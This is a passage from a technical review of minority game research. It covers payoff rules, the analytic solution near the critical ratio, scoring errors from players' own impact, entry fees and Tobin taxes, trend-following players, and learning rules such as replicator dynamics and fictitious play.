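They trace the effect to the order in which real histories occur. At small α, each history tends to occur twice in 2^(M+1) rounds, with left winning once and right winning once. The points then cancel and the tables return to nearly equal scores, so the same overreactions can happen again. Random histories don't follow this order, so larger gaps build up between the scores and players switch tables less. Real histories therefore help the group slightly when α is large and hurt it when α is small, but the curve has the same general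 shape with real or random histories.

### Rewards that depend on the size of the minority

All these simulations give each winner one point, however many winners there are. In many real situations a smaller minority gets more per head, as when a few animals share the food at a quiet feeding ground. In *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, Li, VanDeemen and Savit tried several rules that tied the payoff to the size of the minority, with 51, 101 and 201 players. Under one rule, the winners shared a fixed prize. Others rewarded small minorities even more steeply, and two favored large ones. They scored tables with the same variable payoffs as players.

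The volatility curve hardly changed, and its minimum stayed at an α of about 0.35. The minimum also persisted under a rule that gave winners ten points instead of one if the minority had exactly 43, 45 or 49 of the 101 players.

This is surprising because the players could sometimes have earned far more by splitting unevenly. One rule pays each winner in proportion to (N/n)², where n is the number of winners. If 101 players split 50–51 and shared the wins equally over time, each would average about 2 points per round. If they took turns being the only winner, each would average 101. But each player would then have to lose 100 rounds out of 101, and Li and colleagues point out that players can't arrange to take turns when they choose the table with the best total score.

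The exception was at small α, where the standard one-point rule gave lower volatility than the others. Under that rule, one win for each side after a given history leaves a player's competing tables exactly tied. Players break these ties by coin toss, so they split fairly evenly every other time the history appears. When rewards vary with the size of the minority, exact ties are rare. Most players then have a favorite side each time the history appears, and the split can be lopsided every time.

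Challet and Zhang had reported in 1997 that rewards could change how players divide. In a game with 1,001 players and M = 4, they gave each winner about N/n − 2 points, which strongly favors small minorities. The distribution of attendance had two peaks, one on each side of an even split. Challet and Zhang took this as a sign that the players had organized themselves to keep the minority small.

But α was only 0.016 in that game, low enough for overreaction to produce lopsided rounds without any special reward. Their comparison game with the one-point rule had M = 8, so the two games differed in both memory and reward. They acknowledge in the 1998 paper that attendance has at least two peaks away from the center whenever α is below its critical value.

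That paper has stronger evidence that rewards can matter in this range. It used 101 players with M = 6 and 15 tables each, and a reward that made the group's total highest when a third of the players won. The most common minority sizes were close to a third. With so many tables per player, the game was well below its critical ratio, where the minority would be small in many rounds regardless of the reward. The reward seems to have influenced the minority's size without leading the players to take turns.

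## Why adaptive agents stop short of equilibrium, 1999 to 2001

Between 1999 and 2001, physicists worked out why players who follow their best-scoring tables don't settle into a Nash equilibrium, even when their memory suits the size of the group. Following the scores makes the winning side hard to predict, but it doesn't necessarily split the players evenly, which is what coordination means here. They fall short of an even split because they make a small error in scoring the tables they aren't using.

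### Predictability and randomness

In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina studied a version of the 1997 model that they could solve analytically. Each player holds two tables. Before each round, all players see the same history, drawn at random from P possibilities, as in Cavagna's test. A player in the minority gains the size of the net vote, A, and a player in the majority loses it. Tables score by the same rule, scaled by 1/P, so a table that names side a (+1 or −1) gains −aA/P points.

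Players choose each of their tables with a probability proportional to e^(ΓU), where U is the table's score and Γ is the learning rate. When Γ is close to zero, players respond only gradually to a lead in the scores. When Γ is infinite, they always use the leading table, as in the 1997 model.

Predictability, H, measures how much a history reveals about the winning side. If ⟨A|μ⟩ is the average net vote after history μ, then

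$$H = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\langle A|\mu\rangle^2$$

Suppose there are only two histories, and the net vote averages +4 after one and −4 after the other. The overall average is zero, but H is 16, and anyone who noticed the pattern could exploit it. If the net vote is instead equally likely to be +10 or −10 after either history, H is zero because the history doesn't help predict the vote, even though every round is lopsided.

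Volatility is made up of predictability and the players' remaining randomness. After any given history, the average of A² is the square of the average net vote plus the variance around it. If players choose their tables independently, that variance is the sum of their individual variances. Let m be the probability that a player uses their first table minus the probability that they use their second. It is 1 or −1 for someone who always uses the same table and 0 for someone who picks one by coin toss. When the two tables name different sides, the player's choice has a variance of 1 − m², and when they agree it has none. Randomly dealt tables disagree about half the time, so

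$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} \approx \frac{H}{N} + \frac{1-Q}{2}$$

where Q is the average of m² over all players. If everyone picks a table by coin toss, both terms are one half and volatility is 1. The group can lower it by removing predictable patterns or by having players stick to one table.

### What the scores reduce

Follow Ana for P rounds, about long enough for each history to come up once. The gap D between the scores of her first and second tables changes only after histories for which the tables disagree. For each history, let ξ be +1 if only her first table names the +1 side, −1 if only her second does, and 0 if they agree. Over these rounds, the gap changes on average by

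$$\Delta D = -\frac{2}{P}\sum_{\mu}\xi^{\mu}\langle A|\mu\rangle$$

Now suppose that Ana used her first table slightly more often, raising m by a small amount ε. The average net vote after each history would change by εξ, so H would change by ε times the expression above with its sign reversed. In other words,

$$\Delta D = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial m}$$

If Ana would raise H by using her first table more, that table's relative score falls and she uses it less. The same is true of every other player, so H falls until no change in how often players use their tables can lower it further. The players are only trying to win, but they remove any pattern in the winning side by exploiting it.

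Volatility responds differently to Ana's choices because sticking to one table also makes her less random. When her tables disagree on half the histories, the slope of the group's total loss is

$$\frac{\partial \sigma^2}{\partial m} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial m} - m$$

The extra term, m, comes from Ana's own effect on the net vote, which her scores ignore.

### Own impact

The error is easiest to see with three players and a single history. Ana and Ben choose left and Cleo chooses right. Each has one table that gives left and one that gives right. If left counts as +1 and right as −1, the net vote is +1.

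| Player | Payoff this round | Points for the unused table | What the unused table would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (left) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben (left) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cleo (right) | +1 | −1 | −3 |

Ana's unused table gains a point because right won, although she would still have lost by going there. Her scores now favor switching, and so do Ben's. If both switch, all three players are on the right and everyone loses. The payoffs in the last column give neither Ana nor Ben a reason to move, so the even split would last if the tables were scored correctly.

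Whenever a player's tables disagree, this method overrates the unused one by two points. This error is small compared with the net vote, which is typically around 30 when 1,001 players toss coins, but De Martino and Marsili explain in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* why it still matters. The other players' votes help a table after some histories and hurt it after others, so most of their effect cancels out, whereas a player's own vote always counts against the table they are using. Averaged over roughly as many histories as there are players, the two effects are similar in size.

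Marsili and colleagues worked out the long-run effect on a single player. Suppose that, leaving out her own vote, Ana's first table would earn 0.4 points a round and her second nothing. Her own vote loses her 1 point a round whichever table she uses, but each table's score includes that loss only in the rounds when she uses that table. If she uses the first table 70% of the time, it appears to earn 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 points a round, and the second appears to earn 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The tables look equally good, so she keeps using both.

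Her actual payoff is then −0.72 a round. She would get −0.60 by always using the first table, but whenever she uses it more, its score drops and the second starts to look better. She would use one table all the time only if its true lead were greater than 1. Physicists call such players "frozen".

### Correcting the scores

Challet and colleagues also considered players who score each unused table by the payoff it would have earned if they had used it. Ana's score gap then follows the slope of σ² instead of the slope of H. The extra term in σ² favors whichever table she already uses more, so mixing is unstable and every player ends up using a single table.

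These end states are minima of volatility and Nash equilibria in pure choices, though each player can choose only between their own two tables. They may not split the players evenly, because the tables may not allow an even split after every history. When every player is frozen, the randomness term is zero and volatility equals H/N.

Full correction requires players to know how the net vote would have changed if they had used their other table. Marsili and colleagues show that a simpler rule does nearly as well. After each round, players add a bonus of η/P points to the score of the table they used. Setting η = 0 gives the usual game, while at η = 1 the group ends up close to a Nash equilibrium.

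In the example above, η = 0.5 would raise Ana's use of her better table from 70% to 90%, and once η reached 0.6 she would always use it. If the others' behavior stays the same, a player's average payoff never falls as η rises towards 1. When η is above 1, players still stick to one table, but it may be the worse one.

The correction also changes the role of the real history. If players see the actual record of past winners and each has settled on one table, the next winner depends only on the last few winners. Play then repeats in a cycle, and in simulations the number of histories in that cycle was proportional to √P. The players' tables have to work together only after those histories, rather than after all P, so volatility falls further.

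### The critical point

For the usual players, Challet and colleagues found an exact solution in the limit where N and P grow without bound while their ratio α stays fixed. Predictability disappears at a critical value:

$$\alpha_c = 0.33740\ldots$$

Below this point, the long-run behavior in the equations changes in kind, which physicists call a phase transition. The table gives values calculated from the solution at and above this point. The last column is Challet and colleagues' lower bound for volatility at the best Nash equilibrium.

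| α | Frozen players | Predictability, H/N | Remaining randomness | Volatility | Best equilibrium, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | under 1% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.63 | 54% | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.337 | 66% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

Marsili and colleagues found in simulations that typical equilibria come close to this bound. In this range, the scoring error reduces the number of winners only modestly. With 101 players at α = 0.63, about 48.6 players win each round at a volatility of 0.22, compared with about 49.3 at 0.08. The reduction is much larger at small α, where the usual players overreact.

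Above the critical value, there is only one stationary state, a long-run pattern in which how often each player uses each table stays constant. Players reach it whatever scores they start with. Some predictability remains because the players have too few adjustable numbers to remove it. To make H zero, they would have to bring the average net vote to zero after each of the P histories, which is P separate conditions, and each player who isn't frozen supplies only one adjustable number, m.

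As α falls, the number of players grows relative to the number of histories. At the critical value, about 66% of players are frozen, and the other 34% are as numerous as the histories. Below this point there are more adjustable numbers than conditions, so the players can make H zero in many ways.

Susceptibility measures how far a small, steady push on the scores shifts long-run play. In the solution it is about 0.1 at α = 10.1, 1.3 at α = 1 and 2.7 at α = 0.63, and it grows without limit as α falls toward the critical value. H is like the height of a surface that the players move down. Above the critical value the surface is a bowl, and a push moves them only slightly from the bottom. The bowl gets shallower as α falls, and part of its floor becomes flat at the critical value. Below that value, some players can change how they use their tables while others compensate, so the average net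 vote stays at zero after every history and the scores give nobody a reason to change back.

Below the critical value, adding players usually stops helping those who ignore their own impact, whereas at a Nash equilibrium it keeps reducing volatility.

Extra tables also help at a Nash equilibrium, but they can hurt the usual players. Marsili and colleagues found that when each player has S tables, the critical value is very close to S/2 − 0.66, which is about 1.34 for four tables and 3.34 for eight. While H is positive, a player has reason to want more tables, because they make patterns easier to exploit. But if everyone gets more, the critical value can rise above the group's α, and further tables then raise volatility back towards the coin-toss level, even when players learn slowly. Marsili and colleagues compare this with the tragedy of the commons.

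### Replica methods and the number of equilibria

The lowest possible H depends on which tables the players happen to receive. Challet and colleagues used the replica method to find its typical value. Physicists developed this method for spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with randomly arranged interactions.

The method begins with a sum, Z, over all the ways in which players could divide their time between their tables, with lower values of H counting for more. The logarithm of Z gives the minimum of H, but it is hard to average over all possible deals of the tables. The average of Zⁿ is easier, because for a whole number n it describes n copies, or replicas, of the same group holding the same tables. The average logarithm then follows from

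$$\overline{\ln Z} = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{\overline{Z^n}-1}{n}$$

This assumes that a formula worked out for whole numbers of copies, n, still holds as n approaches zero, so mathematicians do not regard it as a proof. The calculation also assumes a very large group with independently dealt tables. It gives the typical H, the share of frozen players and the critical value, but not how long the group takes to settle or whether it oscillates on the way.

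Replica symmetry is the further assumption that any two copies resemble each other to the same degree. This is reasonable for H, because its surface has only one valley. The symmetry breaks for volatility, which has many separate minima, one for each equilibrium, so two copies may settle in the same minimum or in very different ones.

De Martino and Marsili show that this happens at every α when players fully account for their own impact. They also calculate that the number of Nash equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players N, with growth approaching 2^N as α goes to zero. The calculation agrees well with complete counts for groups of up to 20 players. Correcting the scores therefore brings back the single-round game's problem of selecting among many equilibria, and the players' initial scores determine which one they reach.

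Above the critical value of α, volatility falls gradually as the bonus η rises from zero. Below it, Marsili and colleagues found that volatility drops abruptly as soon as the bonus is positive. The bonus breaks the tie between otherwise equivalent states, moving players toward those in which more of them stick to one table. If players had been overreacting together, volatility can fall by several orders of magnitude.

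### Starting scores and learning speed

Players can fall short of equilibrium by settling in the wrong place, settling in a place that depends on where they started, or never settling. The scoring error causes the first problem at every α. Learning more slowly doesn't solve it, because slow learners still minimize the same function. In *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, Marsili and Challet proved that volatility above the critical value of α does not depend on the learning rate when payoffs are proportional to the net vote. In simulations of the original one-point rule, the learning rate had at most a very weak effect on volatility.

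Starting scores have a lasting effect only below the critical value. Suppose Ana and Ben hold the same two tables. Every result changes their scores by the same amounts, so if Ana starts with a stronger preference for the first table, the difference between their preferences never changes. Exact duplicates are rare in a large game, but the scores can change in only P independent ways. Below the critical value, more than P players are still adjusting, so some combinations of their score gaps keep their starting values.

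This can be an advantage, because players with strong initial preferences are more likely to keep using one table. Marsili and Challet compared groups of different sizes facing the same number of histories:

| Below the critical value | σ² as players are added | Volatility, σ²/N |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong initial preferences | stays constant | falls as 1/N |
| No initial preferences, slow learning | grows with N | stays roughly constant |
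| No initial preferences, fast learning | grows with N² | grows with N |

The third row is the period-two pattern from the earlier simulations. Slow learning prevents it because one result barely changes which table a player is likely to use. Marsili and Challet give an approximate learning rate above which a steady state becomes unstable:

$$\Gamma_c = \frac{4}{(1+\sqrt{\alpha})^2(1-Q)}$$

At α = 0.1 with no initial preferences, the threshold learning rate is about 2.6. The threshold rises with Q, so groups that start with strong preferences can learn faster before they begin to swing. Volatility rises even below the threshold. Marsili and Challet's formula for slow learners implies that, at α = 0.1, raising Γ from near zero to 0.1 increases volatility by about a quarter, from 0.44 to 0.55.

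Players can also learn by batch updating, in which they make one adjustment to their scores based on the average result over all the histories, instead of adjusting after each round. Heimel and Coolen studied this version in *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game* because it is easier to solve. The batch game has the same critical value as the usual game and the same stationary state above that value. Batch updating doesn't correct the scoring error, and starting scores still matter below the critical value.

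Heimel and Coolen found that, as α approaches zero, volatility can either grow like 1/α or shrink in proportion to α. The high-volatility outcome exists only if players start with weak preferences. They estimated that half the initial gap between a player's two scores must be below about 0.242, and simulations with 4,000 players were consistent with this.

Updating scores in batches can also produce oscillations that smaller steps would avoid. *Stationary states of a spherical Minority Game with ergodicity breaking* finds oscillating solutions in a mathematically simpler variant when scores change in batches, but none when they change continuously. In the standard game, though, updating after every round doesn't prevent swings if players always use their highest-scoring table.

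### Do the averages hide anything?

The argument that players minimize H replaces their random choices with averages. Other physicists objected that the fluctuations around these averages are not negligible, even in a large group. Coolen recounts the dispute in *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games*. It was hard to settle because the two sides used different versions of the model and some simulations had not run long enough.

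Marsili and Challet accepted much of the objection in 2001. They derived new equations in which the scores fluctuate randomly, with a strength that depends on the volatility. The long-run frequencies with which players use their tables still minimize H. But H need not fall from moment to moment, except in the limit of very slow learning. A later review, *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets*, calls H a "pseudo-Hamiltonian" because its minima describe the steady states but the learning process doesn't follow it exactly.

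Fluctuations in players' scores affect volatility only below the critical value. Above it, the scores fluctuate independently, so volatility is still predictability plus each player's own randomness. Below it, the scores of different players fluctuate together, which adds a third term. Higher volatility then makes the scores fluctuate more, which raises volatility further. This feedback explains why the learning rate matters only below the critical value. At α = 0.1, Marsili and Challet's predictions agreed closely with simulations of 160, 320 and 640 players, apart from differences at high learning rates that shrank as the number of players grew. But they assumed that the fluctuations are about equally strong after every history, which they could not prove in general.

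Heimel and Coolen used generating functional analysis instead of the averaged equations. This method tracks the probabilities of whole sequences of play and averages them over all the ways of dealing the tables. In a very large group, this reduces the game to a single representative player, whose score gap depends on random noise and that player's own past choices. Unlike the replica method, the analysis doesn't require the players to be minimizing anything, so it also applies when they oscillate.

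Coolen and Heimel then extended the method to players who update after every round. Coolen reports that the extension confirmed the critical value of 0.33740 and the replica results above that value. Below it, players who update after every round behave differently from those who update in batches. The method also showed that both sides in the dispute had described the fluctuations only approximately, and that an exact description would have given the right equations for the group as a whole.

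These equations are still exact below the critical value but very hard to solve there. Coolen could derive only some of the long-run behavior, such as how volatility changes as α approaches zero. *Polynomial rate convergence to an invariant measure for the continuum time limit* (Ortisi, 2007) later showed that the continuous-time version with two tables per player has a stationary distribution, in which the statistics of play stay constant over time. It also derived an upper bound on how the time needed to reach that distribution grows with the number of players.

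## Entry fees and players who follow the crowd, from 2000

In the earlier games, everyone has to play in every round and everyone wants to be on the less crowded side. From about 2000, physicists relaxed both conditions, mostly to make the game more like a financial market. Some let players stay out unless playing looked profitable enough, which works like an entry fee. Others added players who gain by joining the majority. In the games with a fee, coordination still means an even split, but players who want to be in the majority would do best if they all chose the same side.

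### Producers and speculators

When α is below its critical value, players can't find any pattern in which side wins and may lose heavily by overreacting. Challet, Marsili and Zhang argue in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* that real traders would leave such a market. But players' payoffs in the usual game always add up to a loss, so it is not obvious why anyone would trade.

They respond by adding a second kind of player, the producer. Producers use the market for purposes other than speculation, such as hedging, so each has a single response table and follows it in every round. Speculators are the usual adaptive players. Because producers never adapt, they create patterns that speculators can exploit.

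Speculators also help the producers. With payoffs equal to the size of the net vote, as before, producers trading only with one another each lose an average of one point per round through their own impact. Speculators reduce this loss by trading against the producers' habits, and eliminate it if they remove every pattern. Speculators themselves gain only if there are enough producers. For a version where each speculator's two tables always disagree, Challet and colleagues calculated that speculators need more than about 1.87 producers per possible history to gain on average.

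In another version of the game, speculators played only when one of their tables had a positive score. This kept the game just above the critical point, because speculators left when there was too little to exploit. Adding producers drew in more speculators.

### A threshold that works like a fee

Challet and Marsili, in *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model*, reduced this to its simplest form. Each speculator has one table and decides only whether to use it. If the table names side a (+1 or −1) and the net vote is A, its score U changes by

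$$U(t+1) = U(t) - aA - \varepsilon$$

In the simplest case, a speculator plays when the score is positive. The threshold ε acts as a fee for each round of play. Suppose a speculator's table would have gained 8 points over 100 rounds. With ε = 0.05 its score is 3, so the speculator plays, but with ε = 0.1 its score is −2 and the speculator stays out. The score is reduced by the fee even for rounds the speculator sat out, because it estimates what playing would have earned.

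That estimate ignores the speculator's own impact, as in the usual game. Suppose a speculator faces a fee of 0.1 and plays half the time, with a score that neither rises nor falls in the long run. Without the speculator's own vote, the table must gain 0.6 points a round, which exactly offsets the fee and the half point that the vote subtracts on average. But in a round when the speculator plays, the vote subtracts a full point, leaving a loss of 0.4 before the fee. The option to stay out therefore doesn't stop speculators from playing at a loss.

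*Effects of Tobin Taxes in Minority Game markets*, by Bianconi, Galla and Marsili, gives equations for very large groups. The table shows values calculated from these equations for a fee of 0.1 and equal numbers of producers and histories. Predictability and volatility are scaled so that both equal 1 in a market with only producers.

| Speculators per producer | Active speculators per producer | Predictability | Volatility |
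|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.15 |

The first few speculators remove most of the predictability. Additional speculators would earn too little from what remains to cover the fee, so nearly all of them stay out and volatility levels off.

With a small subsidy instead of a fee (ε = −0.01), Challet and Marsili found that the number of active speculators kept growing even after the winning side had become unpredictable. Volatility fell to a minimum and then rose again. In an unpredictable market, a typical table roughly breaks even, so any fee gradually lowers its score and any subsidy raises it. With one producer per history, activity and volatility jump at ε = 0 once there are more than about 4.15 speculators per history.

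Close to this line, groups of limited size produce bursts of very lopsided rounds, similar to the bursts of large price changes in real markets. With a fee of 0.01 and 20 speculators per producer, the frequency of large net votes fell with their size at about the rate seen for stock price changes. Challet and Marsili took this as a sign that real markets operate near a critical point, but the bursts disappear as the group grows. Yeung and Zhang caution that the same statistical pattern can have other causes.

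### Taxing each trade

In 1972 the economist James Tobin proposed a tax of 0.05 to 0.5% on currency trades to discourage speculation. Supporters expect it to calm the market by reducing trading. Critics reply that speculators also correct mispricing, so driving them out could make prices less stable. Bianconi and colleagues tested this by adding a tax τ to the speculators' threshold ε, for a total charge of ε + τ. Producers also pay the tax, but they always keep trading.

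The tax's effect depends on how crowded the market is. One speculator and one producer per history is well below the critical number of speculators, and there the tax had little effect unless the total charge approached 1. With 60 speculators per producer, an intermediate tax greatly reduced volatility in simulated markets of roughly 400 to 850 speculators. The same tax does much less in a very large market, where volatility is already low.

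A tax stabilizes play by keeping speculators from crowding in and overreacting together, but it also leaves patterns that nobody finds worth exploiting. With 60 speculators per producer, the equations for a very large market give predictability, on the same scale as the table, of 0.002 at a total charge of 0.1, 0.05 at 0.5, and 0.19 at 1. Volatility changes little between charges of 0.1 and 0.5, but is about 80% higher at 1 because too few speculators remain to offset the producers.

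Tax revenue from speculators peaks at a rate close to the one that minimizes volatility. Even so, the equations imply that producers would pay about three quarters of the tax at a total charge of 0.5, because they trade in every round and most speculators stay out.

The tax also makes the market settle faster, in a time inversely proportional to the total charge. Bianconi and colleagues replaced speculators at random with newcomers who had new tables and zero scores. At very low charges, the group changed faster than it could settle, so volatility stayed high however large the market was. A higher tax let the players settle into a more even split before too many of them had been replaced.

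These results don't support a particular tax rate. With ε = 0.01, substantially reducing volatility required a tax more than ten times as large as the speculators' profit margin, which Bianconi and colleagues say may be unrealistic. The assumption that producers never leave also makes the tax look better. If the tax drove away businesses that use the market for hedging, speculators would have less to exploit and less reason to trade.

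### Costs to play in two studies from 2026

In *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, Chan and Galla (2026) tested whether a cost to play also stabilizes games without a minority rule. In their model, each player faces every other player in a separate two-player game with randomly drawn payoffs. Producers always take part, while speculators learn how often to play and pay ε each time they play.

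In simulations with 100 players and moderately competitive payoffs, learning converged in most games when the cost was above the threshold the theory predicted, and in few when it was below. The reason is similar to the one in the minority game, where speculators who play less disturb one another less. But convergence here means only that players' probabilities of taking part stop changing, because these games have no sides to divide evenly.

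The share of speculators had a less regular effect. At some costs, adding speculators first made learning unstable and then stable again. Chan and Galla suggest that when speculators replace most of the producers, they have less to profit from, so each speculator plays less often.

The bar in the El Farol problem can charge for entry too. Polenakis and colleagues describe a bar that learns to predict attendance, raising its prices when it expects a crowd and offering discounts when it expects a quiet night. Customers learn at the same time, so prices and attendance can keep changing in response to each other. A discount may fill the bar, the crowd may put people off the following week, and the bar may then cut its price again. The study is a theoretical proposal without simulations, and it assumes rather than proves that learning settles down.

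Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to go to a bar, and a visit is worth 10 points minus a tenth of a point for each person there. If entry is free, everyone goes and the visit is worth nothing. If entry costs 5 points, 50 people go, which gives the greatest possible total value, 250 points. The bar collects all 250 points in fees, so customers are no better off than with free entry unless the bar returns some of them.

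Polenakis and colleagues warn that a profit-seeking bar might charge too much and leave space unused. Overcharging is a risk when some people value the bar more than others, but in this example the customers are identical. They keep coming until a visit is worth exactly what it costs, so the bar's revenue equals the total value of the visits, and the most profitable price is also the most efficient.

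### When traders want to be in the majority

Whether a market rewards traders in the minority depends on how the price moves after they trade. Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, showed that the same trading rules can lead to either a minority game or a majority game, depending on what traders expect.

Suppose the last price of an asset was $1. Sixty traders each spend $1 on it and 40 traders each sell one unit, so the new price is $60 divided by 40 units, or $1.50. Each buyer gets two thirds of a unit. The gains and losses that traders expect depend on where they think the price will go next:

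| | Price expected to return to $1 | Price expected to rise to $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 buyers | −$0.33 | +$0.33 |
| Each of the 40 sellers | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |

Contrarians expect the price to return to its old level, so they believe the minority did better, while trend followers expect the price to keep moving in the same direction and believe the majority did better. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* derives these payoffs for any division of buyers and sellers.

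These are only expected payoffs, but traders' experience may not correct their expectations. Marsili found that expectations are self-fulfilling in both games. Prices tend to reverse if most traders bet against price changes, and trends continue if most traders follow them.

### Mixing the two kinds of player

De Martino, Giardina and Mosetti, in *Statistical mechanics of the mixed majority-minority game with random external information*, put contrarians and trend followers in one game. Contrarians score their two tables in the usual way, while trend followers reward tables for naming the majority side. Contrarians therefore reduce predictability, H, and trend followers increase it.

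When trend followers make up less than half the players, the group can still remove every pattern in which side wins, provided α is below a critical value. That value falls as the share of trend followers grows, from 0.337 with none to about 0.08 at a quarter and zero at one half. Above one half, the winning side is partly predictable at every α, and volatility rises sharply.

Even a population of only trend followers need not reach a consensus. De Martino and colleagues' solution implies a volatility of about 2.4 when there are as many histories as players, compared with 0.35 for the usual minority players. With 101 players, a volatility of 2.4 corresponds to a typical split of about 58 to 43. Each player has only two randomly dealt tables, which often give the same side, so many players cannot join the majority. If players could choose sides freely, all could gain by agreeing on one.

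Players can form a stronger consensus on how to respond to a particular history. When there are few histories relative to players and the starting scores favor one history, many players may learn to take the same side whenever it appears. In a market, this would look like a sudden rush to buy or sell.

### Following small trends and opposing large ones

The same trader may also follow a trend at first and turn against it later. De Martino, Giardina and colleagues, in *Generalized minority games with adaptive trend-followers and contrarians*, modeled this by changing the reward with the size of the net vote. If x is the net vote divided by √N, a table that names the +1 side gains

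$$F(x) = x - \kappa x^3$$

and a table that names the other side loses the same amount. When x is small, the first term is larger and the majority side gains. When x is greater than 1/√κ, the second term is larger and the minority side gains. Raising κ makes players turn against the crowd sooner.

With many histories per player, behavior changed from majority-like to minority-like at κ ≈ 0.37. Below that value, each player settled on one table, and above it, all players kept switching. A rough calculation gives a threshold of 1/3. If the net vote follows a bell curve with the same spread as coin tosses, the cubic term is on average 3κ times the size of the first term, so the two cancel when κ = 1/3.

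With few histories, the group tended towards a division at which neither side gained. For 101 players and κ = 1, this is a net vote of about 10, or a split of roughly 56 to 45. Play was mostly erratic, but in calmer periods trends formed and lasted for a while.

Whether players see the game's real history can matter more when they tend to follow the crowd than in the usual minority game. In *Coordination, intermittency and trends in generalized Minority Games*, Tedeschi, De Martino and Giardina found that when players saw the real history, a slight tendency to follow the crowd changed group behavior dramatically, and trends repeatedly formed and collapsed.

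### Who plays and which side they want

A fee and a changed reward affect the group in different ways. With a fee, Challet and Marsili showed that speculators' long-run participation minimizes

$$H + 2\varepsilon\sum_i \phi_i$$

where φ is the share of rounds in which a speculator plays. The second term makes participation costly, but everyone who plays still wants to be in the minority and so helps to remove patterns. Rewarding players for joining the majority makes them strengthen those patterns instead. A fee therefore changes who plays, whereas a changed reward changes which side each player wants.

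The option to stay out can still change which kind of game the group appears to play. In *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model*, traders are rewarded for joining a majority that forms later, but they may decline to trade when their preferred action conflicts with their price expectations. For some settings, the group then behaves as if it were playing a minority game, even though no rule rewards being in the minority.

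## Learning rules that reach an even split, and rules that freeze short of it

Players who follow their best-scoring tables don't settle into a Nash equilibrium, even in the plain game without entry fees or trend followers. From the mid-2000s, economists and physicists looked for learning rules that lead players to one. In this work, coordination means an even split. Several rules produce such a split, but most of them then leave the same players losing in every round.

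Kets and Voorneveld compared learning rules from economics and found that they lead to different outcomes.

### Copying what pays

The replicator dynamic comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each stand for a large population, and one member of each population plays in every encounter. Some members always go left and the rest always go right. Those who earn more have more offspring, so the better-paid choice spreads. If p, q and r are the shares of Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's populations that go left, Ana's share changes at the rate

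$$\dot p = p(1-p)(1-q-r)$$

The last factor is the advantage of left over right for Ana, as in the single-round game.

If play starts with p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, left is better for Ana by 0.4 and worse for Ben by 0.4, so Ana's share rises and Ben's falls. The two sides are equally good for Cleo and stay so as Ana's and Ben's shares move apart. Play ends with Ana on the left, Ben on the right and Cleo tossing a coin every round and never winning.

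Kets and Voorneveld found that, for any odd number of players, play converges to the equilibria in which at most one player randomizes. The game's potential rises until the shares stop changing, and only these equilibria are stable. When three players each toss a coin, a slight bias by one of them can upset the equilibrium, as in the single-round game.

Convergence can fail if players adjust in steps. Dindo (2005), in *A tractable evolutionary model for the Minority Game with asymmetric payoffs*, studied one large population in which a side's next share is proportional to its current share times its payoff. Suppose the payoff is 3 on the minority side and 1 on the majority side, and 60% of players go left. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for left and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for right, so a third of the players go left next time. Left is now the minority side with a payoff of 3, so the same calculation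 brings its share back to 60%, and the population alternates between these two values forever.

Dindo found that the population can settle at an even split if payoffs fall gradually as a side fills up. In the simplest version, with payoffs between 1 and 3, a side's payoff near the midpoint must fall by less than 0.08 for each 1% of the population that joins it.

### Replies with some noise

In stochastic fictitious play, players assume that the others will keep choosing each side as often as they have so far. They choose the side with the higher expected payoff, after a random shock to the payoffs. With shocks of a standard form, Ana goes left with probability

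$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1-q-r)}}$$

where q and r are now the probabilities that Ben and Cleo go left. When β is zero, the shocks drown out the payoffs and Ana tosses a coin. When β is large, she nearly always picks the better side. Play settles where each player's probability is the right noisy reply to the other two, which game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium.

Players who all toss fair coins meet this condition at every β, because neither side then has an advantage. At β = 6, there is also an equilibrium in which Ana goes left 93% of the time, Ben 7% and Cleo 50%. Kets and Voorneveld identified the Nash equilibria that such solutions approach in the three-player game as the noise disappears: the six even splits, the six equilibria in which one player tosses a fair coin and the other two always choose opposite sides, and the one in which all three players toss.

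Everyone tossing coins is therefore a possible outcome under this rule, but the equations imply that players would not stay there when noise is low. If Ana leans left by one percentage point and Ben leans right by one, each one's noisy reply is to lean by β/4 points, so the lean grows when β is above 4.

The process raises the sum of the game's potential and a bonus for randomness that shrinks as β grows. All equilibria with at most one mixer have the same potential, so the bonus determines which of them play approaches. With little noise, play should end near a state in which one player goes left, one goes right and the third tosses a coin.

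### Best replies to recent play

Under other learning rules, players respond only to the last few rounds. In a rule that Hurkens proposed in 1995, each player forms some belief about the others that fits their recent choices, then makes any choice that is best under that belief. Kets and Voorneveld point out that this rule gives no useful prediction for the minority game, because all players keep using both sides.

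Adding a recency bias gives a sharp prediction. With this bias, a player who is indifferent between the sides repeats their latest choice, which helps keep the losers in an even split from switching sides and breaking it up.

The bias isn't enough if players remember only one round, because a crowd that starts on one side then keeps crossing over together. With a memory of two rounds, play can go like this:

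| Round | What the players expect | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting point) | left, left, left |
| 2 | All expect the others to repeat round 1 | right, right, right |
| 3 | Ana and Ben expect the others to return to left; Cleo expects them to repeat round 2 | right, right, left |
| 4 | All expect the others to repeat round 3 | right, right, left |

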